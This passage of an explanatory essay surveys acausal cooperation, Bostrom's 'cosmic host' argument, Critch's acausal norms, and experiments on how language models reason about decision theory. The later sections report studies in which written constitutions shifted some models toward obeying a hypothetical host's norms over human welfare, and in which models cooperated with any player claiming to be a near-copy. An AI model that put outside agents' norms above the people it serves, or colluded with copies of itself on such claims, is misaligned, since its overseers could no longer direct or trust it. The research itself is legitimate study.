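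The critic imagines Alice playing a prisoner's dilemma after lunch and asks whether she should think her choice more closely tied to that of her pre-lunch self or that of a cooperator from another galaxy. She should obviously pick her earlier self, but this shows only that correlations with strangers are weaker, which defenders of ECL already assume. There may also be enormously many strangers. The critic also thinks these links are fragile, because even a change of mood could alter how a person assesses them. But this would weaken her links with like-minded agents too, and the model depends mostly on how the two kinds of correlation compare. The case against ECL therefore requires strangers' choices to be several times less correlated with ours than those of like-minded agents, and nobody knows how to measure this across species.

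If DiGiovanni is right, the wager becomes stronger. Most of the agents linked to an altruist would share her aims, so evil twins would be rare. She would then have more reason to take one box and less reason to serve anyone else's values.

### Finding out who influences whom

An agent that is unsure how its choices correlate with those of others might try to find out more, but learning what others will do can remove the benefit of cooperating. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden worked out which evidence is worth having if nobody can predict anyone else's choice.

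When both sides are in the same position, the result agrees with common sense. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and the correlation between their choices is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. The average is 0.3, so paying $1 brings in an expected 90 cents and isn't worthwhile. If both can find out the actual correlation and pay only when it is 0.5, each expects to gain 25 cents, minus the cost of finding out.

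The result is more surprising when influence runs only one way. Suppose Alice thinks her choice influences Bob's, Bob thinks his influences Carol's, and Carol thinks hers influences Alice's, each with a correlation of 0.5. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice should send money to Carol, who thinks she can influence Alice, because this suggests that Bob will likewise send money to Alice, who thinks she can influence him. If Alice sends money to Bob instead, this suggests that Bob will send money to Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice.

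Now suppose that each link is equally likely to be complete or absent, and that for 10 cents anyone can find out which is true of one link. Alice then has three policies to consider, and Bob is likely to follow the matching one if her choice influences his:

| Alice's policy | Expects to pay | Expects to receive | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always send $3 to Carol | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
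| Send it only if Alice influences Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Send it only if Carol influences Alice | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

If Alice checks whether Carol influences her before deciding whether to pay, Bob will check whether Alice influences him. He will then pay in exactly the cases where her choice made a difference. Alice's only reason for paying is her possible influence over Bob, but if she checks for that instead, Bob will probably check whether he influences Carol, and half the time he will find that he doesn't and send Alice nothing.

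Finnveden found this conclusion "quite wild", because it implies that agents have no reason to learn whom they influence unless this also tells them something else, such as who influences them. Agents also have to ignore their own choices as evidence. Once Alice takes her own decision as given, nothing Carol does makes it more or less likely, so Carol appears to have no influence over it. Finnveden thinks Alice can safely use any evidence except her own choice and its physical effects.

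The evidence might also be philosophical, such as what Alice would conclude about a correlation if she thought about it longer. Finnveden admits that standard probability theory handles this kind of uncertainty badly. If correlations are subjective, longer thought may lead Alice and Carol to different conclusions.

His analysis complicates the plan of leaving ECL to wiser successors. Suppose Alice and Bob each build a program to play a prisoner's dilemma, and two cooperative programs would almost certainly act alike. If Alice's choice of program tells her nothing about what Bob will build or how his program will play, she does best to build one that always defects, despite the correlation between cooperative programs. An agent that follows EDT therefore wants its successor to help the agents whose choices were correlated with its own when it designed the successor. A future AI acting for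 people on Earth would have to work out which agents' choices were tied to those people's choices, and these might not be the agents that the AI itself resembles.

### Whether to act on a guess

The critic who compared minds with animals concludes that ECL shouldn't change which causes people work on. Someone who guesses wrongly about what her distant counterparts want gives up something she values and probably gets nothing in return. Even Carlsmith, who rejects CDT, wrote in 2021 that any such efforts with our current understanding would probably look very misguided in hindsight.

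Nguyen and Aldred agree that agents with very different options may find it hard to tell which of their acts correspond. They mention an unpublished argument that this problem alone makes ECL irrelevant. Like Finnveden, they answer that the matching choice can be abstract. In their version, it is a commitment to serve the combined values of everyone the agent cooperates with through ECL.

A commenter doubted that people can make such a commitment. Intending to help others doesn't make your future self do it. That future self will choose in a particular situation, and that choice will be evidence mainly about agents in similar situations. People could make themselves more likely to help, for instance by spending time with those who have different values, but the more specific the method, the fewer distant agents are likely to be choosing anything similar. The objection applies less to an AI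 that could reliably commit itself by changing its own code.

A broader worry is that people may acausally influence things too strange for them to understand, with effects that could be very good or very bad. Nguyen and Aldred answer that this would be true whether or not anyone thinks about ECL. They are right, but their answer gives no reason to expect that acting on ECL will do good.

Nguyen and Aldred, like Oesterheld, would leave most of the details to the future. For now, they especially want people to make powerful AI systems more likely to engage in ECL, even those whose goals turn out badly. A commenter replied that nobody is likely to solve decision theory in time to specify such reasoning safely, so it would be better to build AIs that are good at philosophy and let them settle the question first. Nguyen largely agreed.

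Estimates of what is at stake vary widely. Oesterheld told Nguyen and Aldred that acting on ECL was worth about as much to his values as a 1.5- to 5-fold increase in the resources held by him and by the agents who share his values and whose choices are strongly tied to his. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, roughly guessed that knowing everything relevant about ECL would be worth 5 to 10 percent as much as knowing everything relevant about how to align AI. He later thought that some numbers behind this guess were too low.

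The Center on Long-Term Risk, whose predecessor first published Oesterheld's proposal, ECL, does not currently treat it as a research priority, according to the center's *Overview* of the work. DiGiovanni, a researcher there, wrote that his critique still basically holds up, but that he doesn't consider it very important compared with other things people could be thinking about.

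## Shared norms among distant superintelligences (2022 to 2024)

An agent that can't tell how closely a particular stranger's choices are tied to its own might still guess a rule that most strangers would accept. A rule also takes less work than trading in pairs. A thousand civilisations would have 499,500 possible partnerships to consider, while one rule, such as a ban on destroying what others value for a small gain, could cover them all. Several writers have argued that distant superintelligences would settle on shared values or norms instead of separate trades, and that people may already have reasons to respect those values or norms.

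### One pact in place of many trades

Scott Alexander's blog post *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), published half in jest on April Fools' Day, gave an early version. It begins with two superintelligences expanding towards each other, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks. Both can work out that the paperclip superintelligence has a 60 percent chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting or dividing the territory, they can replace themselves with a single successor that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix and uses each resource for whichever item it suits better. Alexander calls this a values handshake.

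In one imagined scenario, superintelligences in separate universes never meet, but they could work out which others exist and what terms those others would accept. Each could then join a pact to adopt the average of everyone's values. Stronger members might insist on more weight for their own values, or they might reason as in the counterfactual mugging and give weaker members' values full weight because they could have been weak themselves. In that case, the pact would maximise the total utility of all its members, which is roughly what utilitarians think morality requires.

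Alexander assumes that joining is always better than staying out, but in Finnveden's three-button game, two players did better without the third. Heinen (2022) argued that acausal trade is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. This mainly challenges Alexander's method, in which the parties simulate one another. FairBot needs its partner's code but doesn't run any simulations.

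### The argument for a cosmic host

In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom (2022) starts from human norms. He treats a society's moral norms as the rules that would describe its members' reactions if those reactions were slightly idealised, for instance by correcting plain errors of fact. These aren't exactly the rules people say they follow, and they don't include every pattern of blame. Groups with norms can sit inside larger groups, as a profession sits inside a country and a country inside humanity. At the highest level, there might be norms among whatever beings have the most influence over the cosmos as a whole. Bostrom calls these beings the cosmic host.

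Two years later, Bostrom built an argument about AI on this idea, starting from the claim that a host probably exists. The host could include civilisations elsewhere in a large universe, the makers of a simulation, gods, and any superintelligences that humanity builds in the future, so one could come to exist even if Earth is alone now.

Some regions probably lie outside the host's direct control, but the host may still care about what happens there. It can influence agents in those regions by making what it does at home depend on how it thinks they behave, as the civilisation with spare planets for gardens did. Those agents may also come under its control later, if they meet a more advanced civilisation or build a superintelligence that joins the host.

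Bostrom next suggests that the host may have norms. He allows that its members might ignore one another or fight, but he describes two ways they could come to act together. They might become alike, for example if societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves all drift towards the same values. Or they might coordinate despite their differences, through contact or by modelling one another. Even enemies can want a common rule, as when two countries at war both wish that a stronger power would make them stop. In the 2022 text, Bostrom adds that a civilisation might simply dislike the thought of other civilisations disapproving of it. Those civilisations could disapprove of a type of act without knowing about each instance.

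Bostrom argues that if there are such norms, people have prudential and moral reasons to respect them. The prudential reason is that things people care about may depend on whether they do. He concludes that any superintelligence people build should be a "good cosmic citizen", which cooperates widely and doesn't insist on its own terms. For instance, the host might give one vote to each person, to each civilisation or to each unit of energy, and he thinks people shouldn't hold out for the scheme they find fairest if the others have settled on a different one.

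### A case with three parties

Bostrom uses an example to explain how a host could care about a region it doesn't control. In his example, *A* and *B* are members of the host, and *h* is an individual outside their control. *B* models *h*, and what *B* does about something *A* values depends on how *B* thinks *h* acts, so *A* wants *h* to act in a certain way.

For example, let *h* be a young civilisation that could either protect the animals on a newly found planet or clear the planet for mining. *B* has animals in its own distant region and tends to protect them if it expects civilisations like *h* to protect theirs. Suppose *A* cares about the animals in *B*'s region but not about those on *h*'s planet. *A* still wants *h* to protect the animals on its planet, but only instrumentally. If *A* cared about those animals for their own sake, it would want this non-instrumentally.

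Let *w* be what it is worth to *A*, in itself, for *h* to protect its animals. Let *v* be what it is worth to *A* for *B* to protect its own, and let *m* be how much more likely *B* is to do so if *h* does. *A*'s stake in *h*'s choice, or the most it should be willing to give up to change that choice, is

*w* + *m* × *v*

Suppose *v* is 30, and *m* is 0.2 if *B* models *h* and zero if nobody does. Let *w* be 2 if *A* cares about the animals on *h*'s planet.

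| What *A* cares about | Stake if *B* models *h* | Stake if nobody models *h* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the animals in *B*'s region | 6 | 0 |
| Only the animals on *h*'s planet | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 8 | 2 |

The instrumental preference disappears if nobody models *h*, or if *B* would protect its animals anyway. The non-instrumental preference is as strong as before, but *A* may be unable to act on it. If *A* doesn't model *h*, it can't make any favour depend on what *h* does, so it can act on the preference only if *h* is so similar to *A* that *A*'s own conduct is evidence of how *h* behaves.

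What *A* wants from *h* also depends on which kind of preference *A* has. Suppose *h* does all it can to protect the animals, but an unforeseeable disease kills them. *B*, which models *h*'s decisions, responds as though the animals had lived. This is a loss for an *A* that cares about *h*'s planet, but not for a purely instrumental *A*, which cares only about *B*'s region. Suppose instead that *B* wrongly believes *h* would protect the animals, and *h* clears the planet. The purely instrumental *A* again loses nothing. It wants *h* to have a character that *B* will judge favourably, and preferably to be easy to predict.

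For *h*, the case resembles an example in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* about a worker, a junior manager and a senior manager. Only the junior manager can affect the worker, but the senior manager can affect the junior manager. The worker should therefore find out what the senior manager wants, since this partly determines how the junior manager will respond. Similarly, *h* may have a reason to consider *A*'s wishes even if only *B* can do anything that *h* values. The worker's task is much easier because the worker can ask around, whereas *h* has to infer what *A* and *B* want and how they are connected. If *h* has purely local values, neither *A* nor *B* can offer it anything unless *h* expects to come within their reach one day.

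Bostrom suggests that links of this kind could help a host coordinate even if its members want very different things. But instrumental preferences alone don't determine what the members will coordinate on. Each might expect young civilisations to protect animals only because the others reward those that do. This practice could sustain itself, but so could rewarding civilisations that build pyramids. Unless someone cares about the animals for their own sake, there is no reason for the practice to concern animals rather than pyramids.

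### Why a host might want superintelligence built here

At present the host could get very little from people on Earth. They don't know its norms, often don't want to follow them, and have almost no power beyond the surface of one planet. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be better placed in all three respects, and that the host may therefore want people to build one.

Both kinds of preference could lead to this wish. An *A* that cares about our region for its own sake would gain because a superintelligence could improve far more of the region than people can. An *A* with only instrumental preferences would gain because a superintelligence could be a trading partner that models other members of the host and responds to them, as *B* does. Those members would also have more reason to model a superintelligence. If nobody models people on Earth today, an *A* with only instrumental preferences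 cares how they behave only where their behaviour affects what they will build.

The host would want a superintelligence here only if it expected our region to be better with one than without. Suppose a cooperative superintelligence is worth 10 to the host and a hostile one is worth −20. The host would then want people to build one only if the chance that it would be cooperative is more than two thirds. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence fully aligned with the host would be fairly safe, since it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer that. This is true by definition, but it doesn't help the host judge a project whose result is uncertain.

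The host's preferences might also conflict with ours. If failures to align AI tend to produce systems with competing goals that need vast resources, the host would probably prefer that people solve alignment first. But if such failures nearly always produce the same goal, and most of the host's members arose from such failures, those members may prefer that we fail too.

Bostrom tentatively concludes that the host would dislike delays that greatly increase the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops to check its safety measures, and competition from rivals limits how long it can pause. In the other, governments impose a worldwide moratorium, which he thinks they could easily end up extending. Timing also affects what kind of superintelligence people build, and Bostrom says it is very unclear whether the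 host would prefer the results of haste or delay. That effect could matter more than the risk of never building one, so the argument gives little guidance on how fast to develop superintelligence.

### Acausal normalcy

Critch (2023) emphasises norms without assuming a host. In *Acausal normalcy*, he argues that what civilisations in general would accept matters more than any deal with a particular partner, and that people who dwell on the worst possible deals, such as the one in Roko's basilisk, are focusing on the wrong thing. A civilisation that produces something widely valued can expect rewards from many others at once, much as one favour could serve all ten of Armstrong's possible partners. Civilisations can also agree on what they won't tolerate and refuse certain kinds of trade altogether. Each has some influence over what the whole group accepts, so Critch describes the group as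 a society as well as an economy.

He doesn't think they would reach these agreements by simulating one another, because nested simulations need too much computing power. Arguments can refer to each other without running on for ever. Critch's example is Payor's lemma, a simpler relative of Löb's theorem. Let *x* be the statement that civilisations support a certain norm, and let □*x* again mean that *x* is provable. Suppose they will support the norm if they can prove that a proof of their support would be enough to make it real. In symbols, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. Then:

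1. By ordinary logic, *x* → (□*x* → *x*).
2. Anything that follows from a provable statement is provable too, so □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*).
3. Combining this with the assumption gives □*x* → *x*.
4. That is now proved, so □(□*x* → *x*).
5. By the assumption again, *x*.

The lemma shows that agents who each wait for the others' support needn't wait for ever. But it holds for any *x*, including a norm about pyramids, so it can't show which norms civilisations would adopt. A later review of *Acausal normalcy* argues that proofs may be the wrong model of such agreements, because searching for them is intractable and nobody knows a natural way to extend the results far beyond programs like FairBot.

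Critch thinks moral philosophers have long been roughly working out the content of these norms by asking what beings who reflect on how to behave should do. His main suggestion is respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. A norm against entering people's homes without permission seems more likely to be widespread than a norm of copying each season's fashions. Anyone can notice a boundary, so an agent that thinks of the norm can easily imagine others thinking of it too. Under the same norm, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and civilisations we can never meet should get it before filling our region with copies of themselves.

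In the comments, Wei Dai asked why civilisations would adopt norms instead of merging their utility functions, as in Alexander's pact. Critch answered that merging leaves a civilisation vulnerable. It has to decide whether to add the utilities or multiply them, and its partner may have exaggerated its preferences to gain more weight. Others might also unite to overturn the result. Civilisations would therefore need rules for dealing with one another before they could merge. This is a good argument that some norms come first, but it doesn't show that respect for boundaries would outlast the merger.

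Critch hopes that thinking about these norms will make people somewhat kinder to one another, but he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them. Bostrom, by contrast, expects a superintelligence to recognise the reasons for complying, although he accepts that it might ignore the moral reasons if it had no moral motives.

### Five assumptions, each resting on the last

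*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) sets out Bostrom's argument as a ladder of assumptions:

- Advanced civilisations and AIs share some form of rationality.
- At least some of them can coordinate across enormous distances.
- They have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole.
- Some of these preferences bind us morally or give us prudential reasons.
- A superintelligence could find out what they are.

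Nobody knows how likely any of these is. But even if each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three.

The ladder was proposed with doubts about even its lowest rung. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver has argued that human-like thought is a recent and peculiar product of evolution, and that there is no general tendency towards it. An octopus, for example, has very capable arms but no technology. Animals also manage well with simple rules of thumb that suit their surroundings, so a successful alien species might never reason about how strangers reason. A host could still exist in a large enough universe, but it would be a small and unusual minority, which weakens the case that its preferences should bind everyone.

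Preferences about the whole cosmos may be rare too. Some civilisations might hide from dangerous neighbours, and others might lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is cooler and computing takes less energy. Others might avoid influencing anyone because they value diversity. A common reply is that a few ambitious groups are enough, since they will spread even if no one else does. This is a reason to expect expansion somewhere, but groups that break away to expand aren't obviously the most likely to keep agreements.

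Coordination could come about in three ways, each with its own points of failure:

| How norms might form | What could prevent it |
| --- | --- |
| Neighbours meet and deal with each other repeatedly | One side is far stronger, or neither can make believable commitments |
| Civilisations settle policies in advance for areas they influence but don't control | The same problems, or conquest is cheaper than influence |
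| Civilisations without contact reason about one another | They decide too differently for their choices to be linked |

Norms of the first kind might cover only what neighbours can check where their territories meet. Only the third route extends to regions that lie beyond each other's horizons, and the ladder's author considers it the most speculative. The case for norms there therefore depends on the same uncertain correlations as ECL, or on predictions good enough to replace them.

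### Whether anyone could know the norms

The review of *Acausal normalcy* imagines that most civilisations hate logarithmic spirals for a reason humans haven't discovered. There would then be a norm against them, and humans would be breaking it unknowingly. Critch suggested that civilisations would probably agree not to have norms that are impossible to discover in the time available. That would excuse beginners like us, if those who set the norms care about beginners.

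Bostrom guesses that people should avoid harming things the host probably cares about, look for cooperation that benefits everyone, add to the resources governed by cosmic norms, and be modest. *What can we say about the cosmic host* proposes a somewhat different minimum. Civilisations should keep accurate beliefs, give some weight to every being whose welfare matters, make preventing extreme suffering their first priority, cooperate with agents whose choices are linked to theirs, and prefer reversible decisions. It adds that people who don't give suffering this priority may leave that item out.

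Neither list would surprise a thoughtful person who had never heard of the host. This may be because human ethics is already close to what most civilisations would accept, or because both writers had only human ethics to work from. The lists would look the same in either case, so their plausibility is not evidence that a host exists.

People could leave the question to a superintelligence and keep resources available until it has an answer. Bostrom sees some merit in this but notes that the host might also care about what people do now. A later, better-informed humanity might have less reason to comply, because some prudential reasons depend on not yet knowing how powerful one is. Reasoning alone may also not establish whether a host exists, and it could take observations, such as signals from other civilisations, to find out. Signals from far enough away will never arrive, so even a superintelligence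 could only infer the norms in the most distant regions.

### Agreement or domination

Bostrom defines the host by whose preferences "dominate", and he allows that its norms might weight members by power or resources. In the 2026 analysis, a "norm" is a rule that several parties expect one another to keep. If a stronger party can impose a rule while giving up almost nothing, that is domination. A weak civilisation may be wise to obey in both cases, but it has less moral reason to respect a rule merely forced on it.

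Powerful civilisations may not be persuaded by Oesterheld's reason for sparing weaker ones, which is that a still stronger one may exist. Suppose a civilisation gives up 1 unit of value by treating a weaker neighbour well and would gain 5 if a stronger neighbour treated it equally well. Let *u* be the chance that a stronger neighbour exists, and suppose that any such neighbour would make the same choice. The civilisation should treat the weaker neighbour well if 5*u* is greater than 1, which means *u* is more than 20 percent. If doing so made the stronger neighbour only 50 percentage points more likely to do the same, *u* would have to be more than 40 percent. The civilisation will become less willing to spare the weak as it grows and finds nobody stronger. An updateless civilisation would still treat them well, as in Alexander's pact, so how the weak are treated may depend on which decision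 theory the strong follow.

Distance offers some protection, because a civilisation can't invade a region it will never reach. It can influence that region only through what it offers or threatens to do at home, though a larger civilisation can offer and threaten more. One commenter on *Acausal normalcy* expected the acausal economy to reflect mainly the values of aggressive expanders, since they would hold most of the resources. Wei Dai thought much of that economy might consist of AIs that their makers had failed to align.

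Bostrom replies to the worry about the weak with examples from human history, where norms that protect them may have arisen because one part of an elite needed popular support against another, or because some powerful people were kind. He expects humanity's say in cosmic norms to be "quite modest". It could be even smaller if, as the review of *Acausal normalcy* suggests, humans are not advanced enough to count, or our treatment of animals has already marked us as defectors whom others may treat the same way.

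### From prudence to morality

A threat can give someone a prudential reason to obey without making it right to obey. Bostrom says that we may be morally required to care about moral norms for their own sake, in which case someone who follows them only from fear of punishment is morally defective. He describes how people can come to value something for its own sake after first valuing it for the rewards it led to. That may explain where moral motives come from, but it doesn't show that a norm absorbed this way is a good one. He therefore needs separate arguments for a moral reason to respect the host.

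One is that morality may partly consist of cosmic norms, or of an idealised version of them. His own account of disagreement makes this doubtful. He imagines two communities, one that thinks everybody ought to favour blue people and one that thinks everybody ought to favour green people. If the two are fairly separate, he says, each can treat the other's "ought" as a different word that needn't concern it. Civilisations beyond each other's horizons are more separate than any two communities on Earth, so people could treat the host's "ought" the same way.

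Bostrom also compares humanity to a passenger in a sleeping compartment whose companions have all asked to keep the window open. The passenger should respect their wishes even if he is strong enough to close it. Similarly, a guest should follow the rules of the house, even odd ones. The guest comparison fits simulators best, because people might be living in their world. Aliens in a distant galaxy are more like the other passengers if they care about what happens here for its own sake, but they haven't asked for anything. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the language models tested in *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026), likewise wrote that deferring to simulators and deferring to aliens would require entirely different norms.

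The remaining argument is that if moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, beings who know far more than we do about almost everything else probably know more about them too. This is a reason to trust their moral beliefs, but not to give them what they want, because a being can know what is right without caring about it. Bostrom also accepts that people may have to work out the host's moral views through their own moral thinking if it hasn't communicated with them. He still thinks it helps to ask how a dispute would look to an observer with a different evolutionary history.

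Acting on these ideas need not involve much sacrifice. In the 2022 text, Bostrom says one good reason to rescue a bumblebee that strays into the house is to "play C with the great unknown", where C stands for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. He doesn't think this requires anyone to calculate the value of every bee, and he considers some effort worthwhile if cosmic cooperation has even a small chance of working. That is reasonable for small kindnesses, which most people would approve of anyway. Using guesses about the host to decide how quickly to build superintelligence would require much more confidence that it exists and that people know what it wants.

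## What language models do with this reasoning (2024 to 2026)

A person can only guess whether a distant civilisation reasons as she does. But a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, often has exact copies running at the same time, because its developer runs the same trained model on many computers. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that different users also tend to pick from the same few leading models, so AI agents that deal with one another shouldn't assume their choices are independent. As a result, experiments can now address part of the question of how to treat a near-copy.

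### Knowing what each theory recommends

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb's problem and similar problems. The current version, DTBench, has 537 questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 test capability, such as whether the model can work out what CDT would recommend in a given situation, and have a correct answer. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model would take one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no agreed answer. Random guessing gets 40 percent of the capability questions right.

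The main result in 2024 was that models with higher capability scores leaned more towards EDT, as did models that scored well on general tests. Oesterheld and colleagues grouped questions about the same scenario to test whether weaker models lean towards EDT just as much but make mistakes when applying it. Even after they allowed for how well a model understood a scenario, its overall capability still helped to predict which theory its answer would favour.

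The capability questions have since become easy. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, answers 98 percent of them correctly (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, confirmed the link between capability and agreement with EDT in the company's recent models. Agreement also rose when Anthropic let a model think for longer. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, lists no decision-theory test.

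The link is much stronger for Anthropic's models than for others. The correlation is 0.97 for Anthropic's models, 0.55 for OpenAI's and 0.8 for all models together. Nobody has established why. Anthropic's more capable models are also its newer ones, so anything that changed steadily from one release to the next could produce the same correlation. One suggestion is that Anthropic trains on more and more text influenced by LessWrong, where most people take one box.

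Wording also affects the answers. In one informal test, Fable took both boxes when asked plainly and one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think. At least some of what looks like a model's own view may therefore be deference to majority opinion among philosophers.

### EDT or something close to it

A model that agrees with EDT on these questions may be following FDT, which gives the same answer to most of them. When researchers asked directly which decision theory is correct, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT 100 times out of 100.

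Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it gave their shared answer every time. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it gave FDT's answer in 10 of them.

One of these cases was XOR blackmail. A perfect predictor knows whether the agent faces a scandal that would cost her $150 million. It sends her a letter asking for $100 million in only two cases, when there is no scandal and she will pay, or when there is a scandal and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so under EDT she pays $100 million to avoid the news that she will lose $150 million. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. Suppose scandals have a 1 percent chance. An agent with a policy of paying gets the letter whenever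 there is no scandal, so her average loss is 0.99 × $100 million + 0.01 × $150 million, or $100.5 million, compared with $1.5 million for an agent with a policy of refusing.

Mythos 5 refused to pay, as both FDT and CDT recommend. It also recognised the puzzle, named the 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares that discusses it, and noted the "expected answer". The transcript is therefore weak evidence of how the model would decide in a situation it hadn't read about.

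Answers from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, fit the FDT explanation less well. Emery Cooper, who checked the dataset's questions, reviewed 17 where Opus 4.7 did not always side with EDT. Cooper judged that EDT and FDT recommend the same thing on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT can't explain the departures from EDT there. Only two were cases where the theories differ because FDT sets aside what the agent has learned.

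Cooper's count excludes another 16 questions that also measure other things. One is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her code will produce an agent closer to CDT than to EDT. Opus 4.7's answer was no every time, which counts as a CDT answer, though someone convinced of EDT might also think the assistant has no such duty.

### A constitution for cosmic cooperation

A model might favour EDT in a quiz but not use it elsewhere. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a project whose main results appeared in March 2026, tested whether written instructions could get models to act on this kind of reasoning, including Bostrom's idea that people should respect the norms of a cosmic host.

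The project began with 37 clauses modelled on an early version of the rules Anthropic wrote for Claude. Six simulated delegates, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and one representing the host, proposed amendments, which a final step combined into a "constitution". One version expressed 10 percent credence in the host and another 90 percent. Models read a constitution and then faced 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and myth, choosing in each between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's norms. The project ran most tests only three times.

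Without any constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's option 18 percent of the time. This rose by 17 points, to 35 percent, with the 90 percent text and fell by 15 points with the 10 percent text. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the host's option only 3 points more often with the 90 percent text. Opus 4.5 replaced many of its human-centred answers, mostly with answers about suffering, and only 4 points went to the host's option. GPT-5.1 became less likely to choose the host's option.

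With 30 scenarios, each is worth about 3 points. Gemini's shift is equivalent to about five scenarios changing answers, and Opus 4.6's to one. Running each scenario three times reduces random variation in a model's answers but doesn't show whether the model would respond similarly to other scenarios.

To test whether Gemini was only reacting to talk of aliens and simulations, the project wrote a constitution that mentioned neither and kept only the advice about choosing policies, such as asking what would happen if agents in general followed the same one. Under this version, Gemini 3 Pro moved even further than before, by 25 points. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, moved by 26 points, compared with 12 under the 90 percent text.

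This is the project's best evidence that Gemini responded to the reasoning itself. But the policy text also left out the rule giving absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, which several models had cited when they turned the host down. In one scenario, following the host meant keeping an engine running that caused simulated minds to suffer. One version of the Chinese model Qwen3, which answered without thinking first, kept it running. The version that thought first refused, arguing that if similar agents everywhere accepted such suffering, they would destroy the basis for cooperating. Removing the rule about suffering might have raised the number of host-aligned answers even if the rest of the text had no effect on Gemini.

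The project also gave models 81 of Oesterheld's attitude questions. With the 90 percent text, preference for EDT over CDT rose by 29 points in Gemini 3 Pro, 12 in Opus 4.5 and 6 in GPT-5.1. Gemini's result fits the idea that it had taken in the evidential reasoning and was applying it to the scenarios. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 seem to have taken in some of the reasoning without becoming much more likely to side with the host. A version of OLMo 3.1, an open model, moved 7 points towards the host in the scenarios but towards CDT on the questions, so it was probably matching the tone of the constitution.

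Gemini also misread the 10 percent text in two panel discussions with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, taking it to express about 90 percent credence in the host. The other models quoted the actual words, and in one of the discussions Gemini accused them of "hallucinating a more comfortable document".

A text with the same length and structure but scrambled content would be a useful control. The project's write-up says that its conclusions would be in doubt if such a text affected Gemini just as much, but reports no result for one. Prompting experiments are also limited, because a model that reads a constitution once is still shaped by all its earlier training. Training on the same constitution might have a much larger effect, or a different one.

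### Playing against someone similar

The scenarios had no other player. *CoopEval* (2026) found that in games with other players, current models mostly act in their own interest unless something gives them a reason to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues tested whether similarity is such a reason. They told nine models that they were playing a single prisoner's dilemma against an agent with a given similarity score, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and collected ten decisions at each level.

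With no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, an old model, chose nearly at random. As the similarity score rose, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100 percent, often because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores, a pattern that fits neither CDT nor EDT. The models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were small, cheap ones, and these companies' strongest models may behave differently.

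Models that took the score seriously usually treated it as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. A few assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice. This is the calculation for near-copies, and with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the score is above about 71 percent. More often, models assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, regardless of the model's own choice. Cooperating is then worth 3*b*, where *b* is the score, and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *b* exceeds a third.

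Kundu and colleagues built a formal model of this reasoning. Suppose all the players plan to follow the same strategy and one of them considers switching to another. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, she assumes that the others won't switch. In their model, she assumes that each of them will make the same switch with probability *b*. If *b* is 0, this is the ordinary Nash condition, and if *b* is 1, the players must choose the strategy that is best for all of them to follow together.

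For values of *b* in between, mutual cooperation is stable only when *b* is at least two thirds. If both players plan to cooperate and one switches to always defecting, she expects 5 − 4*b*, as with a near-copy. That is less than the 3 she would get by cooperating if *b* is more than a half. But she could also defect only occasionally. At *b* = 0.6, for instance, defecting one time in six is worth about 3.02, slightly more than always cooperating.

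The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. As similarity rose, Hofstadter's kind of reasoning became more common, appearing in up to 96 percent of the transcripts, while concern for the players' joint welfare stayed rare. The written reasoning fits the models' behaviour here, though it isn't always a faithful record of why a model made a choice.

It is less clear that the models were weighing evidence about the other player. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. The choice of questions used to produce the score made little difference, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity for themselves, they nearly always rated it as very high. An agent this easily persuaded would cooperate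 with any stranger who claimed to be a copy, as well as with actual copies. Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference.

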